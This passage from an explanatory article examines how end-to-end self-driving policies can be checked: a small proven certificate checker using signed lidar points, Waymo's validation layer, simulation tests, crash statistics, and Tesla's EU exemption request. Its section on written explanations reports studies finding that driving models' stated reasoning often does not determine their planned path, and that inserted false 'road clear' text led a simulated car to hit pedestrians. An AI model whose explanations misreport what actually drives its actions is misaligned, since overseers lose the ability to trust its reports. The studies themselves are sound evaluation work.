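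Their checker therefore has no perception. The main system has to give it a *certificate*, which consists of the proposed action and a selection of lidar points that show the way is clear. The sensor signs the points so that other software cannot alter them. The checker tests three conditions:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the car's path.
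- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

Together, these conditions rule out any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. The main system may leave out points it takes for snow. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch as well, the certificate has a gap larger than permitted and the checker rejects it.

The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate, and the team proved the checker correct by hand. On a one-tenth-scale car, it accepted certificates despite confetti that imitated snow, and rejected them when the main system had filtered out thin cables that imitated branches.

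An end-to-end policy does not produce such a certificate. But the certificate in this experiment came from an ordinary snow filter, so a similar program could select lidar points along whatever path a policy proposes. Engineers would then have a checkable requirement that does not mention pedestrians. This would not work for Tesla's cars, which have no lidar. It also covers only obstacles already in the path, so it would miss a person about to step off the kerb. With the nuScenes lidar, whose beams are 71 centimetres apart at 30.5 metres, the checker could not rule out a person lying on the road at that distance.

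Waymo's validation layer compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and separate from the driving model. An AI-based layer can probably judge more situations than 32 lines of code can, but it is much harder to verify. The layer may also not be fully independent, because Waymo's 2025 description lists signals for validating trajectories among the outputs of the same model that plans them. If that model misses a pedestrian, the validation layer may miss the pedestrian too.

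### Tests on recordings and in simulation

An *open-loop* test gives the policy recorded sensor data and compares its planned path with the path the human driver took. The policy's decisions never affect what it sees next. Waymo calls this insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and Elluswamy warns that excellent open-loop results may not carry over to driving. The 2026 comparison mentioned earlier found no significant correlation between path errors and driving quality, which supports both views.

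A policy can score better than another on a recording but be worse at staying in its lane. Suppose a policy always plans a path that drifts to the right by 10 centimetres a second. In a recording, every plan starts from the human driver's position, so after three seconds the path is 30 centimetres off. On the road, the drift accumulates. The car in the lane-keeping case study had 95 centimetres of room on each side, so it would leave its lane after 9.5 seconds. A policy that strays 40 centimetres alternately left and right would score worse on the recording but stay in the lane.

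Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar effect with Alpamayo 1.5. When they inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model planned to travel an average of 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. When they inserted the text throughout a closed-loop run, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds.

Closed-loop tests need a simulator that produces the next images in response to the car's actions. Tesla trained a neural network to do this for all eight cameras. The company uses it to replay old failures with new software and to add dangerous events, such as a vehicle cutting in. Elluswamy considers it fortunate that the simulator can learn from the same data as the driving policy, but the two may therefore share weaknesses. If the recordings contain hardly any children running out from behind parked vans, the policy may respond badly to this event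 and the simulator may depict it badly.

### Accident statistics

Crash rates measure what the system requirement is about, and they can be measured for a car with any architecture. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that over more than 170 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on crash severity.

Tesla's figures for its supervised system are harder to interpret. Its *Article 39*, a dossier for European approval, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions, depending on road type, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, all of which may affect when drivers switch the system on. The figures also measure the policy together with a human who can correct it.

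In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to the system. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to show that automated cars kill less often than human drivers, whose rate is about one death per 100 million miles. They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but as 凤凰网 notes, this does not mean 25 times fewer accidents.

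Even precise crash rates do not show which part of a network to correct. They can establish that a car is safe enough, but only after it has driven enough miles to measure them.

### Written explanations

Some driving models generate a text explanation before they plan a path, such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". Engineers could treat this text as the missing perception interface and require it to mention every pedestrian in the road. This requirement would help only if the planned path depended on what the text means.

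Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the meaning of the text, for instance from "stop" to "keep going", kept the images the same, and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the path planned with the unedited text ended on the side the text announced.

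| Model | Effect of changed meaning, relative to blank cameras | Path ends on the announced side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.5 to 10% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | Below 5% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2 to 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14 to 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's explanations may be less reliable than they look. Its path nearly always matches the direction stated in the text, but changing the text has little effect on the path, so the two probably match because both depend on the same images. Nothing ensures that they will still match if the model misreads an unusual scene.

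The Alpamayo models' low scores may partly result from how the test determines direction. The models' texts often describe a small movement within the lane, such as moving left to pass a stopped truck, but the test determines direction from the side on which the path ends. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 15 m/s that moves half a metre left in its lane still ends up about 5.1 metres to the right after five seconds.

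Nguyen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. In their simulations, text about an obstacle made the car slow down, and text about a clear road made it speed up. They caution that the model was trained on real images, so in a simulator it may rely on the text more than usual. The two studies are compatible if the meaning of the text influences this model but the images usually matter more.

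That influence can be dangerous. When the researchers inserted text saying the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without that text, it always stopped. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car, which is easier to see.

Training can bring the text and the path closer together. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that additional training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent. In artificially altered scenes, it responded to rare events 1.6 times as well as an existing model. But they point out that a model can write perfectly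 consistent text and still compute its path in some other way.

To restore the interface completely, engineers would have to make the path depend only on the text, which would then have to meet the detection requirements derived for a perception network. In the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5's text output included a pedestrian in the car's lane in only 76 per cent of the steps in which the pedestrian was 10 to 20 metres away, too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop.

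### What regulators ask for

European rules for driver-assistance systems mostly set limits on what the car does. Tesla argues in its dossier that a learned policy is incompatible with parts of UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, because the policy doesn't follow fixed rules. The company therefore applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which requires evidence that a new technology is at least as safe as the rules demand. According to Elluswamy, Tesla had begun offering the system in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania by June 2026.

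The requested exemptions involve some rules that are easier to check than others for an end-to-end policy. One exemption concerns a limit on sideways acceleration, which engineers can calculate from the trajectory alone. Another would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected to keep up with traffic. Checking that rule requires knowing the true limit and the speed of the surrounding cars, which again requires a trusted view of the road.

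Tesla supports its application with collision rates, tests on fixed routes and data on driver attentiveness, rather than a proof about the network. This evidence suits a system that a person supervises, but it does not establish how often the policy would have hit someone if the driver had not intervened.
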